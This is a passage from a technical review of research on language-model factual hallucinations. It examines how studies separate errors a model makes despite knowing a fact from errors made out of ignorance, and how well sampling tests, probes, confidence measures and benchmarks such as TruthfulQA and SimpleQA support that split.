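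It is even riskier to conclude from a failed correction that the model lacks the fact. The instruction failed to correct 49 to 91% of HK+ errors, and steering failed to correct about 80 to 87% on TriviaQA, although the model had answered each of these questions correctly six times out of six. An HK- error that remains after an attempted correction could therefore also concern a fact the model knows.

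The two checks give only a rough idea of how many HK- questions concern known facts. Suppose that a correction works as often on these questions as on HK+ errors, and never works on unknown facts. The instruction corrected 2% of HK- errors and 25% of HK+ errors, which implies that about 8% of HK- questions concern known facts. Steering on TriviaQA corrected 6% and 17%, which implies about 35%. Lucky guesses bias both estimates upward. The known facts among HK- questions are probably harder to recall than those among HK+ questions, which would bias both estimates downward.

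### Training the model on other facts

Gekhman and colleagues could check their SliCK labels by training the model instead of relying on a second prompt. If the model seemed not to know a fact only because it handled the question format badly, training on similar questions should help it answer correctly. They trained copies of PaLM 2-S on facts from one category at a time, plus one copy on the natural mixture of categories, and tested each copy on facts from every category. The training and test facts did not overlap, so training could not supply the answers.

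The table gives the accuracy of each copy on facts labelled HighlyKnown and Unknown. Short training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data. Long training lasted 50 passes.

| Trained on | HighlyKnown, short | HighlyKnown, long | Unknown, short | Unknown, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown facts | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
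| MaybeKnown facts | 98.4% | 97.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| WeaklyKnown facts | 95.0% | 73.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Unknown facts | 95.6% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Natural mixture | 98.0% | 95.5% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Accuracy on Unknown facts stayed between 0.4 and 3.2%, and accuracy on HighlyKnown facts was at least 95% in eight of the ten cases. The two exceptions, 73.5% and 55.8%, came after long training on WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts. Mislabeling probably doesn't explain them, because accuracy was still at least 95% after short training on the same facts. The long training seems to have damaged the model's recall of other facts, as in the later experiments by Kaplan and colleagues.

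The two middle categories were also in the expected order. After short training, the copies correctly answered 53 to 70% of MaybeKnown facts and 6.5 to 14% of WeaklyKnown facts.

This is probably the most convincing check, but the labels it tests rest on 170 answers from ten prompts. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer prompts to assign the labels, the trained model got more of the facts labelled Unknown right. *HACK* uses six answers from one prompt, so its HK- group probably contains a larger share of facts the model could produce after some practice. The SliCK check also covers only one model. A natural next step would be to repeat it on the HK- questions for Llama-3.1-8B, which Kaplan and colleagues have already trained in a similar way.

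### Reading the errors by hand

The checks above assume that the grading is correct. Simhi and colleagues found one correct answer among 40 supposed errors, an observed grading error rate of 2.5%, but the usual two-sided 95% interval extends to about 13% (the one-sided limit is 11%). Ten correct answers among 400 would have given the same observed rate, but with an upper limit below 5%.

A larger sample would also make it possible to estimate the rate of grading mistakes separately for the two kinds of error. If the 40 answers had the same mix as Llama's labelled errors on TriviaQA, only four to eight were HK+. Grading mistakes may well be more common among HK+ answers, because a model that knows the answer is more likely to write a valid variant of it.

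Details of the matching rule can affect the labels too. Simhi and colleagues also accept a lower-case version of a capitalized gold answer, but only if it has more than three letters. For the TriviaQA question of which insect Isle of Wight disease affects, the gold answer is "BEE", so a model that wrote "bee" would apparently be marked wrong. Mistral answered "The Whitefly" and "Mosquito", so the rule did not affect its HK- label here.

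Reading the answers can show whether an error is really an error. It can't show whether the model knew the fact.

### Looking for the labels in the model's activations

If the two kinds of error arise differently inside the model, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) should tell them apart. In WACK, Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes to sort answers into errors made despite knowing (HK+), errors made from not knowing (HK-) and correct answers, using up to 1,000 examples of each. Probes on the last layer were right 60 to 70% of the time with the snowballing prompt and about 50% with the other prompts, compared with 33% for random guessing.

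These three-way scores of 50 to 70% don't prove that the activations distinguish the two kinds of error. A probe that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, but couldn't tell the two kinds of error apart, would classify every correct answer and half of the errors correctly, for an accuracy of 67%. A probe that recognized the questions the model had failed in the knowledge test, but couldn't tell HK+ from correct answers, would also reach 67%.

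The better evidence comes from probes that classified questions only as HK+ or HK-. Their accuracy sometimes came close to 80% with snowballing, and with the milder prompts it stayed above the 50% expected by chance. The activations differ between the two groups, but this may reflect how familiar the subject is rather than whether the model knows the individual fact. HK- questions are probably about more obscure people and places, so a probe could do well by detecting familiarity alone. Comparing HK+ and HK- questions about equally well-known subjects would help rule this out.

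Simhi and colleagues also tested whether probes that separate HK+ errors from correct answers still work when the errors are elicited with a different prompt. In *HACK*, a probe trained with one prompt and tested with another came within five percentage points of one trained and tested with the same prompt. In WACK, probes trained on snowballing errors and tested on Alice-Bob errors lost about five points on average in the 15th layer.

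Simhi and colleagues conclude that the prompts elicit errors with a similar mechanism, so that researchers can use any of them to study HK+. This is plausible, but many of the same questions fail under several prompts. A question could appear in a probe's training data under one prompt and in its test data under another, which would make the transfer look better than it is. Keeping each question in only the training set or only the test set would prevent this. Either way, the transfer results can't support the HK- label, because these probes were trained and tested only on questions that the model had passed in the knowledge test.

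### False ignorance: facts a model has but does not produce

An HK- label is misleading if the model has stored the fact but can't produce it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with seven to nine billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, because each has a single answer that is hard to guess.

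For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers at a temperature of 1, and had a language model grade them. If the gold answer was missing from the list, they added it. They then tested whether the model could rank the right answers on the list above the wrong ones, even if it would never have written them. Their measure of knowledge for a question q is

K_q = (number of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of all pairs),

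where each pair consists of a correct answer a and an incorrect answer ã, and S is a score that the researchers obtain from the model. The score can be external, such as the probability that the model writes the answer, or internal, such as the output of a probe. If K_q is 1, every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma's list had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, including "BMW", which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The correct answer had the higher probability in only three of the eight pairs, so K_q was 0.375. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight, although Gemma had never written "Volvo Buses", the gold answer.

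Across the three models, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong one. So about one in six of the questions the model never got right (9 out of 56) may concern a fact it has stored. A stricter count, which also requires the model to give the gold answer a probability below 1%, comes to 7.2% of all questions.

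More sampling would hardly help with these facts, so a knowledge test with six answers would miss them. The HK- label is still correct by its own definition, since the model never gave the right answer, but "ignorance" is the wrong explanation. The distinction also matters in practice, because choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, and would have raised it to 32.0% if the gold answer had always been on the list.

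The share of one in six depends on how well the probe measures knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the answers to these. It could still rank the gold answer first by luck, especially when the list is short. Random scores would put the gold answer above four wrong ones 20% of the time, but above 50 wrong ones only 2% of the time. The probe might also respond to where an answer came from, because the gold answer was added from a database while the wrong answers came from the model. To test for this, researchers could add a wrong answer from the same database, such as another person's spouse, and count how often the probe ranks it first.

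Grading also matters, because one wrongly graded answer can decide whether a question counts as perfectly ranked. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge this and had people check the grader's accuracy. The gap also varies between models. Averaged over the four kinds of question, the probe's K was 57% higher than the best external score for Gemma but only 14% higher for Llama, so a single correction for false ignorance would not fit every model.

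Rewording the question can show, without access to activations, that a model knows some of the answers it was labeled as not knowing. As Kim and colleagues added paraphrases, they relabeled 18 to 24% of the confabulations as semantic illusions because a new wording had produced the right answer. They therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on the knowledge that prompting can't reach. The labels became fairly stable at about ten paraphrases, when their agreement with the labels from all 30 was about 0.8 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

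Some of the questions that moved may have done so because of lucky guesses. Gemma answered half of its semantic illusions correctly in no more than about 17% of the wordings, and Llama answered half of its own correctly in no more than about 13%. Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases hinted at the answer by comparing the probability of the gold answer after the original question and after each paraphrase. The difference centred on zero, which makes hints unlikely but doesn't rule out guesses.

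### False knowledge: facts a model only seems to have

The opposite mistake is to count a fact as known when the model has only guessed it. This is most likely when a question has few plausible answers. Mistral may have been guessing when it changed its answer about the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. A model that knew only that Java is in Indonesia, which lies between the two oceans, would have an even chance of guessing right. It might repeat the right guess throughout the knowledge test, then switch oceans when the prompt changed, and the dataset would record an error despite knowledge.

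*Inside-Out* reduces the risk of counting a correct guess as knowledge by using questions whose answers are hard to guess. With TriviaQA, researchers could ask the same question about invented places. If Mistral also puts a made-up Indonesian trench in the Indian Ocean, its answer about the real one is weak evidence of knowledge.

Wrong or outdated gold answers can produce either kind of false label. TriviaQA dates from 2017, and some of the records and offices in its questions now have new holders. A model that always names the new holder is labeled HK- for a fact it knows. If a model instead names the old holder under the reference prompt and the new one after a request for accuracy, the dataset records the true answer as an HK+ error. Other gold answers depend on convention. One example question in WACK is about the number of continents, with seven as the true answer and six as a false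 one, but schools in some countries teach six.

These mistakes matter most for HK+ because the group is so small. With the truthful prompts, Llama had 15,829 known answers on TriviaQA, and 842 of them became HK+ errors. If 5% of the known answers, or 791, were really guesses, the effect on the HK+ group would depend on how easily a different prompt changes a guess.

| Share of guesses that fail under the eliciting prompt | Guesses among the 842 HK+ errors | Share of the HK+ group |
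|---|---|---|
| 5.3% (same as all known answers) | 42 | 5% |
| 25% | 198 | 23% |
| 50% | 396 | 47% |

Guesses probably fail more often than stored facts, so the second and third rows are more realistic than the first. In the third row, a mislabelling rate of 5% in the knowledge test leaves almost half of the HK+ group mislabelled. The same rate does much less harm among the HK- questions, where the mislabelled share stays at 5%. Reading the errors by hand would not reveal the mislabelling, because the answers are false whether or not the model knew the fact.

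Contamination on this scale would also make remedies look weaker than they are. Steering corrected 16.8% of Llama's HK+ errors under the truthful prompts and 4.7% of its HK- errors. If 47% of the HK+ errors were failed guesses, and steering corrected these no more often than HK- errors, it must have corrected about 27% of the genuine HK+ errors to reach 16.8% overall.

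## Could confidence, internal signals or control of the training data replace the sampling test?

Repeated sampling can count a guess the model repeats consistently as knowledge, and it can miss a fact that the model has stored but rarely produces. Researchers have therefore also looked at the model's confidence in its answer, the internal computation that leads to the answer, and the contents of the training data. These are informative, but unlike the knowledge test, none of them directly measures whether the model can reliably produce the gold answer.

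### Three measures of confidence

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* apply the same three measures to the model's wrong answer, under the prompt that elicited it.

- Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the first token of its answer. If the answer begins with a word like "The", the researchers skip to the first token with content.
- Probability difference is the gap between the two most likely tokens at that point. A token with a probability of 45% is a clear favourite if the next one has 5%, but not if the next one has 44%.
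- Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The researchers sample ten answers at a temperature of 1 and one at 0.1, and a second language model groups those that mean the same.

The formula for semantic entropy is

SE ≈ −(1/C) Σ log p(c_i | x),

where C is the number of groups and p(c_i | x) is the probability of group i given the prompt x. If all the answers mean the same, the result is 0. If one group has 80% of the probability and another has 20%, it is about 0.92. "Polar bear" and "The polar bear" fall into one group, so hesitation between the two phrasings doesn't count as uncertainty.

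To separate certain from uncertain answers, both papers choose the cut-off t that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (correct answers with certainty below t).

In an invented example, five wrong answers have certainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and five correct answers have certainties of 0.25, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.5, one of the five wrong answers counts as certain and one of the five correct answers counts as uncertain. Any cut-off below 0.4 or above 0.6 misplaces more answers in total.

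The researchers set the cut-off using equal numbers of wrong and correct answers. If they kept the natural proportions, correct answers would dominate the sum and lower the cut-off, so more errors would count as certain. The equal split is therefore the more cautious choice for a study that aims to show that such errors exist.

### Confident errors on known facts

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* calls a confident HK+ error CHOKE (Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence), and *HACK* calls it certainty misalignment. Averaged over the realistic prompts, between 9% and 43% of HK+ errors are confident. The table gives the shares for three of the models.

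| Measure | Dataset | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct | Gemma-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| Token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Probability difference | TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
| Probability difference | Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.7% |
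| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% | 24.0% |

The choice of measure can double the figure, as it does for Mistral on Natural Questions. Each model also has its own cut-off for "certain". With the school-project prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a token probability of 0.5 or higher, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of 0.9 or higher. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the smaller Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so.

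*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives one example from each of six models.

| Model | Question (shortened) | Answer under the reference prompt | Answer counted as an error | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Measure of the number of species in an area | Biodiversity | Species richness | 0.31 |
| Llama | Who wrote the song "The Climb"? | Alexander | Miley Cyrus | 0.42 |
| Mistral | Random change in the genetics of a small population | Genetic drift | Mutation | 0.49 |
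| Gemma-Instruct | Who played the mom on *Lost in Space*? | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 |
| Llama-Instruct | Gas given off by concentrated hydrochloric acid | Hydrogen chloride | Hydrogen gas | 0.98 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Publisher of the third Harry Potter book | Scholastic | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 |

Two of these six "errors" are arguably correct. Ecologists use "species richness" to mean the number of species in an area, and Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 remake of *Lost in Space*. In the question about hydrochloric acid, the right and wrong answers begin with the same word, so the token probability of 0.98 is weak evidence that the model was certain which to choose. The semantic entropy for that question was close to zero, which is better evidence of certainty.

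Six chosen examples can't give an error rate for the labels, but grading mistakes may be more common among the confident errors than among HK+ errors in general. A model is often confident when it is right, so correct answers that the grading rejects will tend to end up in this group. The filters for synonyms and near-matches would not remove a second correct answer such as Molly Parker. Anyone using the confident errors should therefore read a sample of them separately.

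### Do the same confident errors recur?

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tests whether confident errors are just noise, in which case a different prompt should produce a different set of them. It compares the Alice-Bob and school-project prompts. For each model, it divides the number of confident errors that appear under both prompts by the number that appear under at least one. It then runs a permutation test, repeating the calculation for 10,000 pairs of random subsets of the model's errors, each as large as the set of confident errors it replaces.

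The confident errors overlapped by 7 to 36%, depending on the model, dataset and measure, compared with 2 to 13% for the random subsets. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Simhi and colleagues found the same in *HACK* across seven groups of realistic prompts. On Natural Questions, the overlap was 13 to 41% for confident errors and 4 to 14% for random subsets.

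An appendix to *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* makes a stricter comparison, with sets of the same size made up of the errors the model was least certain of. The table shows the overlap between the two prompts on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability.

| Model | Random errors | Least certain errors | Most certain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 22.6% | 28.2% |
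| Gemma | 3.5% | 18.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama-Instruct | 7.3% | 10.4% | 19.4% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 8.0% | 14.4% | 36.5% |
| Gemma-Instruct | 8.1% | 19.4% | 35.7% |

In the base models, the least certain errors recur almost as often as the most certain ones. Much of the result therefore seems to arise because a model's certainty about a question stays similar when the prompt changes. The result shows that confident errors aren't noise, but it is weaker evidence that they are a separate kind of error, at least in base models. The test also can't rule out faulty labels, because a question with two correct answers could produce the same confident "error" under both prompts.

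### Why low confidence does not mean ignorance

*HACK* combines the two properties in a grid, in which C stands for certainty.

| | High certainty (HC+) | Low certainty (HC-) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer (HK+) | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Does not know it (HK-) | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The names in the bottom row are a little misleading. An "uninformed guess" may come from false information the model memorised, and "informed hedging" does not require the model to express doubt in words.

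Treating low confidence as a sign of ignorance would mislabel most HK+ errors. The model had passed the knowledge test on all of them, but only 9 to 43% were confident, and the other 57 to 91% fall into the "hesitation" cell. Many correct answers to known questions also had low certainty. High confidence is not a reliable sign of knowledge either, because a model can be confident in a falsehood it has learned.

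Confidence measures how strongly the model favored the answer it gave, while the knowledge test measures whether it can produce the correct one. A low token probability for "Arctic fox" shows that the model had little confidence in that answer under that prompt, but not how likely it is to say "Polar bear" under another prompt.

Neither paper reports how certain the models were of their HK- errors. Comparing this with how certain they were of their HK+ errors would show how well confidence separates the two kinds, and researchers could do it with the questions they already have. If the models were much less certain of their HK- errors, confidence would at least be useful for a first rough sorting.

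Researchers could replace some of the sampling by directly calculating the probability of the gold answer under the reference prompt, which five sampled answers only roughly estimate. They would need access to the model's probabilities and would have to add up those for the different ways of writing the answer. The test would take less computation and be more precise, but it would still depend on a single prompt and be unable to tell a firm guess from a stored fact.

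The grid matters for evaluating remedies. Simhi and colleagues define a CM-Score, the share of confident HK+ errors that a remedy handles. Methods that decline to answer when confidence is low performed well on errors overall but much worse on this score. This is partly by definition, because the score counts only errors selected for high confidence. Probes performed more evenly, so they depend less on low confidence, which these errors lack.

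### Testing whether an answer depends on the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, label errors by intervening in the model's computation. In their example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama's name often appears near Chicago in training data, so the model may have used a real association to reach a false answer. If it gives Portland as the birthplace of an obscure person called Brenda Johnston, it may have used no information about her.

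To distinguish these cases, the researchers block attention from the tokens of the person's name. Attention carries information between tokens, so the model then has to continue the sentence with little or no information about whom it concerns. They compare its probabilities for the next token before and after the block, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

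P and Q are the two probability distributions, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 if the two distributions have no token in common. For example, if we group all other tokens together and blocking the name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 70% to 2%, the divergence is 0.43. If the probability of "Portland" falls only from 10% to 6%, it is 0.004.

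The cut-off is the average divergence for the model's correct answers. A wrong answer above it is an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer is an unassociated one. This cut-off is high, since many correct answers must also fall below it, so some "unassociated" errors may depend on the subject as much as an ordinary correct answer does.

Cheang and colleagues applied the method to 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and took one greedily decoded answer to each.

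| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up about 16% of LLaMA's errors, but the share is larger for better-known people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most page views, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so almost three in ten errors were associated.

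Associated errors look much like correct answers inside the model. Both depend on attention from the name, which is expected because the researchers used that attention to assign the labels. But they found the same similarity when they altered the model's representations of the name and of the last token before the answer. Unassociated errors depended much less on either representation.

This affects how well detectors work, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

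| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

A count of page views, made without examining the model, detects LLaMA's unassociated errors about as well as the probability of the answer does, and nearly as well as the probe. This strengthens the suspicion that probes that separate HK+ from HK- errors may partly detect how familiar the subject is. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

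### Why reliance on the subject is not knowledge of the answer

The intervention traces only the source of the wrong answer, so associated and unassociated errors can each be either HK+ or HK-. A model that answers "Chicago" because it associates the city with Obama might be able to answer "Honolulu" under another prompt, or it might have learned no other city connected with him.

| | Reliably says "Honolulu" under the reference prompt | Never says "Honolulu" there |
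|---|---|---|
| "Chicago" depends on Obama's name | HK+, associated | HK-, associated |
| "Chicago" does not depend on it | HK+, unassociated | HK-, unassociated |

Cheang and colleagues did not run a knowledge test, so their data can't fill in this table. If their prompts had served as reference prompts, every error, including the associated ones, would be HK- or in the middle range, because one wrong greedy answer is enough to rule out HK+ in *HACK*.

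Researchers could combine the two methods by blocking the subject in questions already labelled HK+ or HK-. This would be especially interesting for snowballing errors. If a model names a wrong person merely because the earlier answers were false, blocking the subject might change little, but if it confuses two related people, blocking the subject should affect the error. Blocking the subject requires access to the model's internals and a question with a clear subject, so it suits "Who is the father of X?" better than much of TriviaQA.

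### The pattern of repeated answers

Researchers have also asked a model the same question many times, sorted its errors by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to predict that pattern from the model's activations. A model that gets the Greenland question wrong might answer "Arctic fox" nearly every time, switch between "Arctic fox" and "Polar bear", or name a dozen different animals.

The sampling test would label the first and third patterns HK- and place the switching pattern in the middle range. But a model that repeats one wrong answer has probably learned something false or confused two facts, while one that names a dozen animals probably has little information. Anyone running the test could record these differences without more sampling by keeping the wrong answers, though six answers would show them only roughly.

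Using a probe to predict the pattern in a model's answers would avoid repeated sampling, but researchers must first sample many answers to train the probe. Probes that detect errors on one dataset often fail on another, so a new set of questions might require another round of sampling. The pattern also describes the model's behaviour under only one prompt, and a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer might answer correctly if the question were worded differently.

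### Training a model on invented people

The most direct way to know what a model has had the chance to learn is to choose its training data. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the employer's city. They trained small language models on 10,000 of these people, using 50 differently worded descriptions of each, and left out the rest. A model can't have memorised anything about the people left out, so any specific answer about them is unsupported.

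The researchers also controlled how well a surname predicts a person's other attributes. With probability ρ, each attribute takes the value assigned to the person's surname; otherwise it is random. At ρ = 0, the surname gives no information about the attributes. At ρ = 0.9, at least nine in ten people with the same surname share, for example, a birth city.

As ρ rose, it became harder to tell the model's answers about people it had read about from its answers about people it had not. The researchers created the unfamiliar people by changing the middle names of the invented people in the training data. Confidence measures and probes both worked much less well at ρ = 0.9 than at ρ = 0. Training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million. Detection also got worse at higher ρ when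 the researchers continued training an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the invented people.

Wang and colleagues give a mathematical explanation for a simplified model. Each question is a point on a sphere with the answer +1 or −1. In some regions 99% of points have the same answer, and elsewhere +1 and −1 are equally likely. The average answer is therefore ±(0.99 − 0.01) = ±0.98 in the predictable regions and 0 elsewhere. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that memorises all its training examples and still generalises well will output values close to ±0.98 for new points in the predictable regions. If the size of the output is the measure of confidence, any cut-off below 0.98 will accept these answers as known. A model that memorised without generalising would be easy to check, but it could not use any pattern in the data.

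The sampling test has the same weakness. Suppose researchers did not know which people were in the training data, and the model always answered with the city assigned to the surname. At ρ = 0.9, it would answer correctly for at least 90% of the people it had never read about, and would give the same answer all six times for each person. The test would count these correct answers as known facts. If a different prompt then made the surname less influential, the model would seem to make errors despite knowing the answers.

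Large models seem to show a similar effect. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, ten times each. They estimated how strongly each question was associated with an answer from how often the subjects of the two appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The stronger the association, the more consistent and confident the answers were. This may be partly because strongly associated answers are more often correct. But in the two smaller models, detectors of wrong answers also became less accurate as the association strengthened, and most were barely better than chance for the strongest associations.

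In one case, a model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" was about eight times as strongly associated with the wrong answer as with the right one. Wang and colleagues think the model very probably saw the correct fact in training, because it is on Wikipedia. Even if it did, this would not count as an HK+ error, because they did not test whether the model could produce the fact.

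### Errors on facts that researchers taught the model

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* uses invented people to study errors on facts that a model has learned. Its dataset, Biography-Reasoning, describes 3,000 people, each with a year of birth, a year of death, a university and a field of study. One of them, Darreus Hsiao, studied dentistry. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of the people and withheld the other 1,000. They used half of the 2,000 in later training and kept the other half for testing.

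In the next stage, they trained one copy of the model on questions about known people only. For four other copies, they replaced all the training questions of one kind, such as those about universities, with questions about the withheld people. These copies were less than half as accurate as the first on test questions of that kind. They were also less accurate on the other kinds of question and on questions about real people and places. The first copy is a control, and its correct answers show that the model could have retained the facts through ordinary question-and-answer training.

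Because the researchers could choose every training example, they could also separate causes that normally occur together, which real questions would rarely allow. Replacing a small share of one kind of question with unknown facts did little harm if the known facts of that kind stayed in the data. When the researchers removed those known facts, so that every example of that kind was new to the model, even a small number of unknown facts did serious damage. In another experiment, training on unknown facts lowered accuracy by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

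The model's attention to the person's name also fell as the share of unknown facts increased, and so did its accuracy. Adding a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its earlier state reduced errors on the affected kind of question. This suggests that a model can learn a fact and still get it wrong because it makes too little use of the subject's name. Such an error could belong in the HK+, unassociated cell, although attention weights measure dependence on the name less directly than blocking the name does.

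### Do invented facts behave like real ones?

Training a model on invented facts lets researchers know what it has read, but it may not have learned all of those facts. In Biography-Reasoning, the researchers reserved half of the people the model learned about for testing and varied the number of descriptions of each of them from 5 to 50. The model may recall someone who appears in five descriptions less easily than someone who appears in 50. A wrong answer after further training could also mean that the model has lost the fact, which only another test of what it can produce would show.

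The facts are also unusual because their wording comes from templates and most of them fit into no wider body of knowledge. A model that has forgotten Greenland's national animal can still make a guess from what it has read about the Arctic, but nothing else it has read would help it work out that Darreus Hsiao studied dentistry. This makes lucky guesses rarer and labels cleaner, but it also removes the clues and misleading associations that surround real facts. The surname correlations restore one such association in a very simple form. The choice of names can matter too. Kaplan and colleagues found that places with realistic names disrupted a model's knowledge far more than places with random codes.

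Biography-Reasoning acknowledges that synthetic text may lack the noise and complexity of natural language. It repeats its main experiments with real questions from EntityQuestions and finds the same patterns, and it checks key results on models with up to 32 billion parameters. However, to find real facts that the model already knew, it has to use SliCK's categories, which depend on repeated sampling.

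The same would be true of anyone who wanted to label TriviaQA questions for Llama-3.1-8B, because outsiders can't choose what its developers trained it on. Invented facts would be more useful for measuring how often the sampling test is wrong. Researchers could teach Llama about some invented people, withhold others, and run the six-answer test on both groups. The share of withheld people for whom Llama passed would show how often the test counts a fact as known when Llama was never taught it. The researchers could also vary how well surnames predict the answers, to see how quickly that rate rises as facts become easier to guess.

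## Why can a generic hallucination benchmark not make this split?

Most hallucination benchmarks are generic, meaning that their items and labels are the same for every model. A generic label depends only on the question and the answer, while an HK label also depends on the model and on its answers under other prompts. Researchers therefore have to test what each model knows and cannot take HK labels from a generic benchmark.

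Two models can therefore give the same wrong answer for different reasons. In the table, Llama's answers are real and the second model is invented.

| Model | Six answers under the reference prompt | Answer under the eliciting prompt | Generic label | HK label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Polar bear every time | Arctic fox | Hallucination | HK+ |
| Invented model | Arctic fox every time | Arctic fox | Hallucination | HK- |

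The generic label is a function g(q, a) of the question q and the answer a. Both rows have the same q and a, so g gives them the same label. The HK label is a function h(M, q, r, e), where M is the model, r is its set of answers under the reference prompt and e is its answer under the eliciting prompt. The two rows differ in M and r, which are not inputs to g, so better grading or more careful gold answers would not separate them.

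A generic hallucination benchmark cannot make this split because its labels come from facts about the world, the model usually sees only one prompt per question, and in some benchmarks another model wrote the wrong answers. The questions can be the same for every model, as they are in TriviaQA and WikiProfile, because researchers can still work out separate labels for each model.

### How generic benchmarks get their items

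Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. According to a commentary on downes.ca, they filtered 437 of them to favour those that GPT-3 got wrong, and wrote the other 380 without this filter. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

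One question is what happens if you wake a sleepwalker, and the listed answer is that nothing in particular happens. A model that answers with a myth may have learned only the myth, or it may also have learned the correction and give it when the prompt reads like a medical textbook. The benchmark counts the same error in both cases. The largest models' poor results are ambiguous for the same reason. These models may have learned the myths more thoroughly, but they have probably learned more of the corrections too.

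In the most common way of scoring TruthfulQA, a program picks the prewritten answer to which the model assigns the highest total log probability, instead of having the model write its own. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examined the errors of Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct under this scoring and found that more than 200 of them, about a quarter of the test set, could have been factually correct. One explanation it gives is that a false option can score highest because its tone is closer to the model's own.

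*HaluEval* (2023) mostly tests whether a model can recognise wrong answers that another model wrote. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) describes the benchmark as having 35,000 samples, made up of 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general queries, which people checked for hallucinations, and 30,000 automatically generated examples for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. For the generated examples, ChatGPT was instructed to write hallucinated answers, and a filtering step selected among them. When ChatGPT later had to recognise the hallucinations in the question-answering part, it was only 62.59% accurate.

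Recognising a wrong answer is a different task from avoiding one. Llama might reject "Arctic fox" when asked to check it, and still write it when asked about Greenland. ChatGPT was following instructions when it wrote the generated answers and may well have known the right ones, so they aren't its own mistakes. The 5,000 checked responses do contain real errors, but only ChatGPT's, and the check did not cover whether it could have answered correctly under another prompt. According to the paper, the benchmark does not cover the reasons behind hallucinations.

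### Short-answer benchmarks

SimpleQA is closer to the questions in an HK+ dataset. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had human annotators write short questions, each with a single answer that would not change over time. The annotators kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. A second annotator then answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two annotators' answers agreed. The final set has 4,326 questions, and the researchers estimate that about 3% are faulty.

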